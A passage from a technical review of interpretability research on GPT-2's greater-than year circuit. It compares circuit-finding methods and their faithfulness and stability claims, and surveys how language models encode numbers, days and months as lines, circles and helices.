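*IBCircuit* selects all parts of a circuit together. It gives each head a weight *λ* between 0 and 1 and mixes the head's output *h* with random noise *ε* that has the same mean and variance as the head's usual output:

$$\hat{h}_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights at once. One part of the loss keeps the noisy model's answers close to the original ones, and the other rewards adding noise. Heads the model doesn't need end up with low weights. The same method works for edges, with one weight per edge.

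*IBCircuit* does not require anyone to design corrupted prompts for the search. On the year task, it was worse than ACDC at recovering the heads found manually, and its small circuits did worse than ACDC's. The two were comparable from about 70 heads upwards. When the methods selected edges instead of heads, *IBCircuit* did better than both ACDC and edge attribution patching, and its probability difference stayed above 50% even with very few edges.

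The paper suggests that the year task is harder for the method because it has many correct answers. The noise may also be a reason. It destroys everything a head carries, including information about the noun and the century, so the search may keep heads that provide this information. The paper's evaluation replaces the start year with 01 and leaves the noun and century intact, so keeping those heads doesn't improve the score. But the same mismatch between search and evaluation exists on the name task, where *IBCircuit* did well, so it can't be the whole explanation.

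### Why the scores do not form a ranking

It would be natural to conclude that 29 heads with 76.5% are slightly better than eight heads with 76.1%, and that both beat the 72.7% of the original circuit. But these scores come from different tests. The results for the manual circuit alone show how much this matters:

| Test of the manual circuit | MLPs | What replaces the rest | Score | Share of the full model's score |
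|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, 7 heads | Only the circuit's paths get the true year | Activations from 01 prompts | 72.7% | 89% |
| Contextual decomposition study, 8 heads | All kept | Average activations on prompts with an impossible end century | 76.8% | 94% |
| Autoencoder study, 9 heads | All kept | Activations from 01 prompts | 71.3% | 93% |

Keeping all the MLPs makes the test easier, because an MLP outside the original circuit can receive the true start year from the remaining heads and help produce the answer. In the original test, the same MLP received 01 as the start year and worked against the circuit. A circuit of heads with all the MLPs intact therefore describes how the start year reaches the last position, but it does not identify which MLPs turn that year into a preference for later years. Hsu and colleagues warn that this difference prevents a direct comparison between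 their results and the original ones.

The choice of replacement activations also matters. Activations from 01 prompts promote endings that are too early. An average over many prompts doesn't represent any particular start year, so it should bias the answer less.

Both 2024 studies also used small samples, evaluating their circuits on 100 prompts. In the autoencoder study, the score varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 27 points, so an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 2.7 points. This may explain much of the gap between the full model's score of 77.0% in that study and 81.7% in the original. Comparing two circuits on the same prompts is more precise, because both probably score lower on the same ones, but a difference as small as 0.761 versus 0.768 still means little without a measure of uncertainty.

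The number of edges in GPT-2 depends on how the graph treats attention heads. There are 32,491 edges if each head has three inputs, but 11,611 if a head counts as a single receiver. "Ten per cent of the edges" can therefore refer to very different circuits. Circuit sizes can be meaningfully compared only when both methods use the same graph.

### From a later year to the next year

The task has also changed. *Certified Circuits* uses a version in which a typical prompt opens with a numbered scenario at a school and continues "The war lasted from the year 1799 to the year". The right answer is 1800 and the wrong one is 1840. A circuit gets a point only if its most probable next token is 1800.

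Both 1800 and 1840 come after 1799, so a greater-than comparison can't distinguish them. A circuit that spread its probability over all later years, which is close to what GPT-2 does on the original prompts, could fail this test completely, while a successor mechanism could pass it without comparing anything. The search also selects for succession, because the corrupted prompt shifts the dates so that 1840 becomes the natural continuation, and the edges that matter are the ones that distinguish the two continuations.

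The tokens also differ. The original prompts include the century, so the model only has to supply a two-digit ending. Here it has to produce a whole year, and GPT-2 has a single token for every multiple of 100. The paper's other example starts in 1399 and its answer is 1400, while the original dataset has no start years ending in 99. If the whole dataset resembles these two examples, a circuit could score perfectly by always outputting the first year of the next century.

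GPT-2 answers this version correctly 100% of the time, but its cutoff sharpness on the original prompts is only about 6%. The two versions therefore seem to call for different behaviour, and perhaps for different components. The paper's result that a quarter of the edges are enough, about 325 instead of 1,300, applies to naming the next year. It does not show that the circuit for comparing years is smaller than previously thought.

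### What the stability guarantee covers

*Certified Circuits* cites a 2025 finding by Méloux and colleagues that the circuits from EAP-IG change markedly when the prompts are merely paraphrased. To address this, it runs the search many times on random subsets of the prompts and keeps only the edges that appear in nearly all the runs.

For the year task, the program starts with 100 prompts and deletes each one with a probability *p* of 0.99. It runs EAP-IG on what remains, repeats this 1,000 times, and keeps an edge if it can be confident that more than a share *τ* = 0.90 of such runs would include it. It discards edges on which the runs disagree. The guarantee then holds for up to *r* additions, deletions or substitutions of prompts:

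$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{\log 0.6}{\log 0.99} \right\rfloor = 50$$

To see why the formula holds, suppose someone changes 50 of the prompts. The probability that a random subset contains none of them is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, and the search then runs on the same prompts as before. The changes can affect at most the other 39.5% of runs, so an edge that was included in more than 90% of the runs will still be in more than 50.5%. With 51 changes, its share could fall just below half.

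So the edge is certain to keep its majority, but its share could fall from above 90% to 51%, which is below the threshold for inclusion. The paper makes the stronger claim that the certified circuit remains unchanged.

A deletion rate of 99% also leaves one prompt per subset on average. The agreement is mostly between circuits that each come from one or two prompts. (About 37% of the subsets would be empty. The program must treat these in some special way, because no edge could reach 90% if an empty subset produced an empty circuit.)

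The guarantee covers only the choice of prompts, so a different corruption, performance measure or search method could still produce a different circuit. It also doesn't rule out a flaw that all the prompts share. If every start year ended in 99, edges that only help with such years would be perfectly stable. The paper also tests its circuits on prompts with a long distracting clause before the answer, and they remain 100% accurate with 80% fewer edges than the EAP-IG circuit. This is some evidence that the circuits don't depend on the exact wording, though the task in these prompts is still to predict the next year.

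Making a circuit more stable can also make it less complete. If two edges do the same job and each is selected in half the runs, the program discards both, so the circuit leaves out something the model uses.

### Does faithfulness depend on the ablation?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argued in 2024 that common faithfulness scores are not robust to changes in how researchers evaluate a circuit. Results on the year task support this, since the manually identified heads keep between 89% and 94% of the full model's score, depending on the test. The circuits in the contextual decomposition study also tended to be more faithful on this task with average activations than with zeros.

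One reply is that the choice of ablation determines what is being measured. Replacing 1741 with 1701 tests which components use the last two digits of the start year, while setting outputs to zero tests which components the model needs for anything at all, including English grammar. The two results need not agree, and a score of 89% is informative as long as it is reported with the ablation used. Hsu and colleagues prefer averages to zeros for a similar reason: an average preserves the general form of the task.

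This reply works for a single well-described experiment, but not for claims that a circuit explains 89% of "the behaviour" or for comparisons of that figure with one from another study. To support such claims, researchers would need to show that the circuit holds up under several reasonable ablations. Nobody has published a comparison of ablations for the full greater-than circuit, with heads, MLPs and edges all tested in the same way.

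Another reply is to check the circuit without replacing anything, as Chen and colleagues did in 2026. Their rankings don't depend on 01 or any other corruption, and they give stronger support to the links between the MLPs than to the links from the heads to MLP 8. But the rankings don't measure effects on the answer, so this approach complements patching and can't replace it.

### Better than chance

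A circuit could also score well by chance. Shi and colleagues proposed formal tests for this in 2024, and Hsu and colleagues apply one of them. They draw random circuits from the model and measure how often the proposed circuit is more faithful. On the year task, their circuit of about eight heads was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits with up to about 60% of the model's heads (about 86). The abstract calls this "80% more faithful", which is misleading because 80% is the share of random circuits that were less faithful, not the difference in faithfulness.

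Beating random circuits is a minimum requirement on the year task, because a few random heads rarely provide a good path from the start year to the logits. The 29 random heads in the autoencoder study scored hardly better than no heads at all. Hsu and colleagues also repeated the draw only ten times, so their estimate is rough. A harder test would compare the circuit with others that share most of its heads, or with the best circuits that other programs find.

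### How many circuits fit?

Even if a circuit passes all these tests, other circuits may do equally well. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what a limited number of experiments can establish in such cases. Its tests on GPT-2 use the name task, but the reasoning applies to any circuit.

One study compared GPT-2 with five models that have the same architecture and differ from one another only in their random training seed. For each model, the researchers tested every subset of the 14 most influential heads, 16,384 in all. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the outputs of a subset of heads with their outputs on a second prompt, and checked whether the model now gave the second prompt's answer. All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate, but changing the answer more than 90% of the time required at least three heads in GPT-2 and only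 two in each of the other models. At a 95% threshold, even among the five models that differ only in seed, some needed two heads and others needed three.

These differences between models show that good performance is weak evidence of which circuit a model uses, but they don't prove that one model has several circuits for a task. A second training run of GPT-2 might well solve the year task with other heads, or with a different division of work between heads and MLPs. The five models are public, so researchers could test this by repeating path patching on them.

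He and colleagues also calculate how much evidence a claim requires. Suppose the claim is that a certain set of heads succeeds on more than a share *τ* of prompts, when its true success rate is *μ*. With a permitted error rate *α*, the average number of trials is at least:

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D}, \qquad D = \mu \log\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}$$

*D* is the average information per trial against the nearest case in which the claim is false. For *α* = 0.05 and *τ* = 0.90, a set with a true rate of 92% needs at least about 1,260 trials, and one with a true rate of 91% needs about 5,230. Halving the distance between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

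Testing many candidates on one batch of prompts and taking the best result is common but much less reliable. In the six models, this accepted a claim that was false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Both 2024 studies of the year task used 100 prompts. An error of half a percentage point would not affect their main claims, but it could change the ranking of circuits whose scores are that close.

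The type of claim matters even more than the number of prompts. A single example is enough to show that some set of heads is sufficient. On the year task, Hsu and colleagues report that the eight manual heads, with all MLPs intact, guess correctly on 98.9% of prompts. If that is the true rate, certifying that these heads succeed more than 95% of the time would take at least 130 new prompts. The audits that He and colleagues ran needed between 3.5 and 19 times the theoretical minimum, so a realistic number is between 450 and 2,500 prompts, which is easy to run on GPT-2.

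Showing that no smaller set is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller set. He and his colleagues did this for all single heads and all pairs in several language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Ruling out as many as 165,600 pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000 trials. They certified the exact size of the smallest sufficient set in six of 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capital cities, the smallest sufficient set had two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

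The greater-than circuit is too large for this approach. It has seven attention heads, and GPT-2 has about 11 billion different sets of six heads, without counting the choices of MLPs and edges. Researchers can show with modest effort that the circuit is sufficient under a given ablation, but to show that it is the smallest such circuit, they would need a mathematical argument that rules out most of the alternatives without testing them.

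## How the models represent numbers

In the greater-than circuit, attention heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and late MLPs use it to raise the probability of later years. How hard this step is depends on the form in which the year reaches the MLPs. GPT-2 could represent 32 as a place on a scale, as a pair of digits, or as an arbitrary label. If it used an arbitrary label, the MLPs would have to memorise which numbers come after 32.

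### The order of the years in GPT-2

Hanna and colleagues looked for an order among the years using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted the model's vectors for 97 prompts, one for each start year from 02 to 98, along the top two directions.

The years lie in order along a curve in the input to MLP 8 at the last position. The inputs to MLPs 9 to 11 look similar, as does the output of a7.h10, one of the circuit's heads. The output of a7.h8, a control head outside the circuit, has no such order.

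Most of this order exists before the first layer runs. The embeddings of the two-digit tokens are also ordered by value, except that 02 to 09 form a separate group. Tokens with a leading zero probably appear mostly in dates, clock times and decimals, which may be why GPT-2 represents them differently. The two groups have merged in the output of a7.h10. Either the attention heads merge them, or the early MLPs do so at the start year's position.

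An ordered curve is only weak evidence for a number scale. PCA produces one whenever neighbouring items have similar vectors and the similarity falls steadily with distance. For *N* such items, the two main components are roughly, up to scale:

$$\text{PC}_1(n) \approx \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi n}{N}\right), \qquad \text{PC}_2(n) \approx \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{N}\right) = 2\,\text{PC}_1(n)^2 - 1$$

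The second component is a quadratic function of the first, so the points form an arch. This arch could appear because certain two-digit numbers tend to occur in similar contexts, even if the model never compared them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls GPT-2's curve suggestive, but notes that it comes from a single family of prompts and that the causal tests did not support it.

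#### Removing the order

Hanna and colleagues ran two such tests. When they removed the directions that PCA had found, GPT-2's performance hardly changed. The second test was the erasure of year information from the heads' outputs, which lowered the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%. The method, LEACE, changes a vector *x* as little as possible while removing its covariance with some property *z*, here the start year:

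$$\operatorname{Cov}(x', z) = 0$$

After this change, a linear probe can do no better than give the same answer every time. GPT-2's score fell by about a fifth, so the information about the year that a linear probe can read matters somewhat.

The PCA test makes it unlikely that GPT-2 depends on those two directions. But the stream has 768 dimensions, and others could carry the same order less visibly. The LEACE result is harder to interpret because information can be unreadable to a linear probe and still be available to an MLP. Suppose five years have the vectors (1,0,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0,0) and so on. Subtracting each vector's component along (-2,-1,0,1,2) makes it impossible to predict the year's value with a linear formula. The five vectors still differ, so an MLP could have a separate neuron that responds to each one and promotes the right endings.

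How much LEACE removes also depends on how the researcher encodes the year. The method removes one direction if *z* is a single number, but it removes every difference between the average outputs for different years if *z* consists of 97 separate labels. Because a single head's output has only 64 degrees of freedom, very little information about the year would remain with 97 labels, and a score of 64.7% would be surprising.

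These results count against the simplest account, in which the heads pass on one number and the MLPs compare endings with it. They fit both a lookup table and an ordered code that uses many dimensions. A more informative test would change the order instead of deleting it. Researchers could give 32 the coordinates of 72 along the curve and check whether the boundary in GPT-2's answers moves to 72.

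### Separating an item's place from its sequence

There is more direct evidence of this kind for Pythia-1.4B. Its successor head uses the same matrix to turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3". That would be easier if the model represented an item's place in its sequence separately from the type of sequence. Gould, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Successor Heads* on the output of MLP 0, which the head reads.

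Let *r(i, s)* be this representation for item *i* of sequence *s*, so that *r*(2, months) belongs to "February". They trained two matrices, one to extract the index and one to extract the sequence type, with the condition that the two must add up to the identity matrix. The index part of one token plus the type part of another should then give a third token:

$$\pi_{\text{index}}\, r(i, s) + \pi_{\text{type}}\, r(j, t) \approx r(i, t)$$

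Combining the index of "third" with the type of "January", for example, should give "March". For pairs of tokens held out of training, the combined vector always decoded to the right token.

Roman numerals were a harder test because the training data contained none. The researchers combined the numerals from I to XII with the first item of each sequence. With "VI" as the source of the index, "1" became "6", "first" became "sixth", "Monday" became "Saturday" and "January" became "June". The method failed mainly on I, V and X. These are also the 9th, 22nd and 24th letters of the alphabet, and the model seems to have treated them as letters, since "V" combined with "1" gave "22".

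When combined with "first", "Monday" and "January", "V" wrongly gave "second", "Tuesday" and "February". V is the 22nd letter, but there is no 22nd month or day of the week, and the model's representation of 22 apparently shares something with 2. In informal tests, the index matrix also extracted 3 from "triangle" and 7 from "week".

The separation is less clean when the successor head takes the combined vectors as input. Given a vector that decodes to "April", the head should produce "May". It produced the correct successor for 90% of the held-out pairs but only 12.5% of the Roman numeral combinations, where it often produced another Roman numeral or an unrelated token. Gould and colleagues conclude that the index matrix probably also contains some information about the type of sequence. So there is good evidence that number words, months and numerals share a code for their place in a sequence,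 but the two matrices do not isolate it completely.

### Features for the last digit

The link between 22 and 2 also appears in a more detailed analysis of the same representations. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on number tokens up to 500 and on the other ordered tokens. For each number, they found the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. This feature was often the same for numbers with the same last digit. On average, 58.5% of the numbers in each group of ten with the same last digit shared the group's most common feature.

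The researchers named these features *f₀* to *f₉*. They found *f₂* in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "second", "twelve" and "February". They found similar features with two other methods. They trained a linear probe to read the last digit from number tokens. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the autoencoder's, and it gave the right index for 94 of 102 tokens that were not ordinary numerals. Several neurons in MLP 0 also respond most strongly to every tenth number.

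#### Turning "fifth" into "seventh"

If the successor head really uses these features, then editing them should change its answer in a predictable way. To turn "fifth" into "seventh", one would:

1. take the representation *r* of "fifth" after MLP 0;
2. measure how much of *f₅* it contains, as the dot product *k* = *r* · *f₅*;
3. subtract *k f₅* and add *k f₇*;
4. pass the result through the successor head and the unembedding matrix.

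$$r' = r(\text{fifth}) - k f_5 + k f_7$$

The edit changes the last digit and leaves the rest of the vector, including the sequence type, unchanged. The head should therefore treat the token as "seventh" and give "eighth" the highest score of all the ordinal words, and it does.

For upward shifts, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, where the researchers had to double the size of the change. Downward shifts mostly failed. When the edit should have turned 35 into 33, the head tended to produce the output for 43. Successor heads are biased towards items that come later in a sequence. The features have no such bias, so the head must get information about magnitude from another part of the representation.

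The edits did not work at all for days or letters. The last-digit probe also failed on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, and on January and December. Feature *f₁* behaves like November, the 11th month, instead of January.

A probe for the last digit of a month's number was right for ten of the 12 months, while a probe for the remainder after division by 12 was right for eight. This suggests that Pythia treats March largely as "the third one", even though months repeat every 12. For days of the week, the last-digit probe got four right and a probe for the remainder after division by 7 got none. But probes for 7 and other primes up to 23 also did poorly on ordinary numbers, so this failure is weak evidence about how Pythia represents days of the week.

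These experiments are stronger evidence than the PCA plots from GPT-2 because changing the features changes the output. However, they test one head in isolation, so they do not show whether the same edit would change how the whole model continues a sentence.

### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues found that in layer 7 of GPT-2, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century are each arranged in order around a circle. They grouped similar features of sparse autoencoders and examined the space that each group covers. Out of 1,000 groups, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a statistical test for features that cannot be split into independent one-dimensional parts.

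The circle of years covers single-token years, which the year task leaves out, so it could only matter for the task if GPT-2 also used it for two-digit tokens such as "32". There is no obvious reason to place 1999 next to 1900, since a century doesn't repeat. PCA produces an arch when similarity falls gradually as years get further apart, which might explain part of the shape.

GPT-2 can't use its circular representations of days and months to do arithmetic. On prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", it got 8 of 49 right, where random guessing among the seven days would get 7. On months it got 10 of 144, where guessing would get 12. Mistral 7B (31 on days, 125 on months) and Llama 3 8B (29 on days, 143 on months) did much better, so Engels and colleagues ran their causal tests on these two models.

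They trained a probe that maps the model's vector for a day, numbered *α*, to a point on a circle:

$$\text{circle}(\alpha) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right]$$

Next they moved the point on the circle from Monday to another day and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the one for the other day. The circle alone therefore contains enough information for the later layers to determine which day the prompt names.

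#### Does the model calculate on the circle?

The patching experiment shows that later layers get the month from the circle, but it doesn't show how the model adds to it. The model might rotate the circle, in which case adding six months would turn it by half a revolution, from August to February. The later layers could instead convert the month into a number and add in the usual way.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports, from a causal analysis, that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" with the same base-10 addition mechanism that it uses for plain numbers, weekdays and hours. August would then count as 8, the sum would be 14, and the model would have to convert 14 to February. This finding fits the last-digit features for months in Pythia and the behaviour of a9.h1 in GPT-2, whose output for "August" favours "eighth" and "ninth" over month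 names.

#### Seven points or a continuous ring

Points between two days on the circle may also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move Mistral's representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, with some further tests in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. In an early layer, they moved the vector for a day around the ring at constant speed. The output changed little near each of the seven days and quickly in between. The same movement in a late layer changed the output more smoothly, which may explain why earlier work found smooth changes.

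Time of day does shift the representation, but only slightly. Clock times moved it by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it about as far as clock times did. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the vector for Wednesday halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours.

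When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vector also stayed near one of the two days instead of falling between them along the ring. It moved towards the centre of the ring as the odds became more even. The results for days in Llama are convincing, although Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not always indicate the states that a model uses. They also note that weekdays are especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven.

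A smooth curve through the 97 points for GPT-2's years is not evidence that the model uses a continuous scale. The year task has no values between consecutive years such as 32 and 33, so a set of separate points in the right order would work equally well.

### A helix for addition

Ordinary numbers need a longer code than days, because they don't start again after seven. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied problems of the form *a* + *b* with numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that a line and four circles describe the models' vectors well:

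$$B(a) = \left[a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \;\text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

The model's vector for *a* is approximately a fixed matrix times *B(a)*. With one circle, this would be a helix, a curve that goes round as it climbs. The researchers also call the version with four circles a helix. The circle with period 10 depends only on the number's last digit, and the circle with period 2 depends only on whether the number is even.

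To add 37 and 45, a model can add angles. On the circle with period 10, the last digits 7 and 5 are at 252 and 180 degrees. Their sum is 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the place of the digit 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 133.2 and 162 degrees, which add up to 295.2, the place of 82. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this larger circle, so a small error would give 81 or 83. The smaller circle corrects it. Networks can add angles through the identity

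$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

and a matching one for the sine. Earlier researchers had found this method, called the "Clock" algorithm, in small networks trained on modular addition.

#### Causal tests of the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran each model on a problem with the wrong first number, inserted the helix's approximation of the vector for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table gives the largest effect at any layer of GPT-J, as a share of the effect of inserting the whole vector. PCA and the polynomial are comparisons with the same number of dimensions or terms as the helix.

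| Task | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 86% | 74% | 37% |
| *a* - 23 | 95% | 83% | 39% |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% | 83% |
| *a* × 1.5 | 66% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of *a* after division by 2 | 113% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve *x* - *a* = 0 | 68% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix outperforms PCA, which picks out the directions that vary most. Removing the helix harms the model's performance about as much as removing the whole vector, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order has no such effect. This is the best causal evidence for any of the number codes described here. But PCA does better than the helix on division, multiplication and solving for *x*, so the vectors must contain useful information that the helix doesn't capture.

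The nine-term polynomial in the table can follow a number's rough size but not the repetition of its last digit. It does poorly on addition and subtraction, where the last digit has to be exact, but does as well as the helix on division by 5. Picking the endings above a start year resembles division in that it depends mainly on size, but the experiments don't cover comparisons or GPT-2.

When GPT-J adds two numbers, its attention heads and MLPs have roles similar to those in the greater-than circuit. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer.

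#### Many heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had studied the same three models and reached a different conclusion. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's summary, the models do arithmetic with heuristics implemented by specific neurons, not with a definite algorithm. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that add numbers somewhat like a lookup table. For example, a feature could respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and make answers ending in 5 more likely.

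These accounts are more compatible than they seem. The helix describes the vectors that the MLPs read and write, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons or features do with those vectors. For example, a heuristic neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could get its input from the circle with period 10, and many such neurons could together write the helix for the sum. The neurons in GPT-2's MLP 10 work similarly, since each has a fixed pattern over the endings and only the sum of these patterns resembles a comparison.

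The accounts imply different errors. A model that relied on separate rules should make mistakes that cluster where a rule is missing. If it instead rotated a helix slightly inaccurately, its wrong answers should mostly be close to the right one on one of the circles, for example ten too high with the right last digit.

### Why magnitude and last digit can coexist

One vector can contain a line, a set of circles and a group of last-digit features in different directions, so the three theories are compatible. They also complement each other. The table shows how far apart some pairs of numbers are on circles of radius 1.

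| Period | 32 and 33 | 32 and 42 | 32 and 72 | 02 and 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 1.90 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circle with period 100 separates distant numbers but hardly distinguishes 32 from 33. The three circles with short periods separate neighbours easily, but each places 32, 42 and 72 at the same point. The period-100 circle also places 98 close to 02, so determining which is larger requires the line as well, or some other signal for where the century starts.

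*Spokes, not a Ring* found a similar separation for days. The time of day and the day lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so components can use whichever they need. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, reports that earlier work on a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and other models found that MLPs mainly use features with long periods to approximate the size of an answer, while attention layers use features with short periods to handle the repeating part.

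#### What the year task needs

A model can score very well on the year task by knowing only the start year's rough magnitude. If it knew only that the year's last two digits began with 3, it could put all its probability on endings from 40 to 99 and get a perfect probability difference for every start year from 30 to 39. The same rule would work for every decade except the last, which has no later decade. A model that knew only that the year ended in 2 could not tell 02 from 92, so it would have no basis for choosing which endings to favor.

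Naming the next year or drawing a sharp boundary between 32 and 33 requires both the decade and the last digit. GPT-2's average cutoff sharpness is only 6%, so its answers depend mostly on magnitude. Still, the transcoder features for even endings and for multiples of 5 suggest that the short periods somewhat influence which later year it prefers.

This may help explain why removing parts of the year's representation hurts performance so little. The short-period components can't identify the decade, but many directions could carry a rough magnitude, so GPT-2 could lose some of them and still distinguish later endings from earlier ones fairly well. A better test of a particular code would erase it and measure the change in the part of the answer that should depend on it. Erasing the last digit should reduce the cutoff sharpness much more than the probability difference, and erasing magnitude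 should mainly reduce the probability difference.

#### Lines and logarithms

Researchers disagree about whether models represent the size of numbers on a logarithmic or a linear scale. Some have found a logarithmic scale, on which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 40 and 80, while others have found that linear probes do better with a linear scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that both findings can be right, because a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight. In its analysis, the logarithm of a number explains 55% to 63% of the variation in distances between representations, while the number of digits explains only 8% to 15%.

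These figures describe the geometry but don't show that a model uses it. In the year task, a logarithmic code would place 92 and 93 much closer together than 12 and 13. If GPT-2 relied on such a code, it should separate valid from invalid end years less sharply when the start year is late in the century. This would be easy to check with the published setup.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, also found directions in the activations of some language models that shift the years the models give for facts such as a person's birth. This suggests that the models represent a year recalled from memory along roughly one dimension. GPT-2 may not use the same representation in the year task, because the prompt supplies the year and the model has to compare a range of possible endings with it.

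### Where the repeating codes come from

The short periods are common across models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds wave-like codes for numbers in ordinary sentences across six models from three families. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, applied a Fourier transform to number embeddings to measure how strongly they repeat at each period. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they tested, including GPT-2, much newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and word embeddings that predate transformers.

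The same peaks appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People write round numbers more often than others, which alone gives the counts a pattern that repeats every five and ten numbers. A peak therefore doesn't show that a model can group numbers by their last digit.

Fu and colleagues prove that the peak is necessary for a linear probe to read the remainder, but not sufficient, because variation among numbers with the same remainder can hide the differences between remainders. Suppose, for example, that a model represented each two-digit number only by the sum of its digits. On average, this sum is one higher for numbers ending in 9 than for numbers ending in 8, so the representation has a clear component with period 10. But 29 and 38 both have a digit sum of 11, so no probe could tell them apart.

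They then trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and tried to read the last digit from the embeddings. They report scores corrected for guessing, which convert to the following accuracies, where guessing would give 10%:

| Training text and model | Accuracy for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer, normal text | 87% |
| Transformer, at most one number in each sequence | 51% |
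| Transformer, numbers swapped between passages | 36% |
| Transformer, every number replaced at random | about 10% |
| LSTM (an older kind of network), normal text | about 10% |

All five models had the peaks, but the last digit was readable in only some of them. The transformer learned the last digit partly from the words that occur near each number and partly from other numbers in the same passage. Models that have never seen an arithmetic exercise can learn which numbers end in 2, as long as the text uses those numbers in related ways.

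Linear probes can miss information that embeddings contain. In the normal transformer, a probe identified a number's last digit 87% of the time but its remainder after division by 5 only 71% of the time, even though the last digit determines the remainder. A single linear step could not group 3 with 8, or 4 with 9, as well as it could identify the last digit. An MLP has a non-linear step and could group them easily. The LEACE result for GPT-2's start years has the same weakness, since it only concerns what a linear readout can find.

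#### The influence of the tokeniser

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch only on addition, with a tokeniser that gives every number from 0 to 999 its own token. The models learned clear codes for the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 when the problems had up to nine digits. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the results depended on the training method and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance.

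The difference comes from carrying. In a long sum, each output token has to be the sum of two blocks and a carry, minus 1,000 if the total is too large:

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \text{carry}) \bmod 1000$$

This forces the model to calculate with remainders, and representing numbers as points on circles suits that well. A sum that fits into a single token does not wrap around. The base also matters. Training on sums in base 15 produced codes for the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, while training in base 16 produced none that the probes could detect.

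In the year task, GPT-2 reads "32" as one token, so one vector has to represent both its magnitude and its last digit. If a tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, the last digit has its own token, but the magnitude depends on the position of each digit, so attention heads have to combine the digits before any MLP can use it. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* credits Levy and Geva (2025) with finding a separate base-10 circle for each digit of longer numbers, which is evidence for such a digit-by-digit code.

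A single-token year such as 1932 has its own embedding, which need not resemble that of "32". GPT-2's circle of 20th-century years and its curve of two-digit endings might therefore be separate representations of nearly the same information. A simple test would be to fit a map from one to the other using half of the years, then check whether it matches each remaining year with its ending, such as 1932 with "32".
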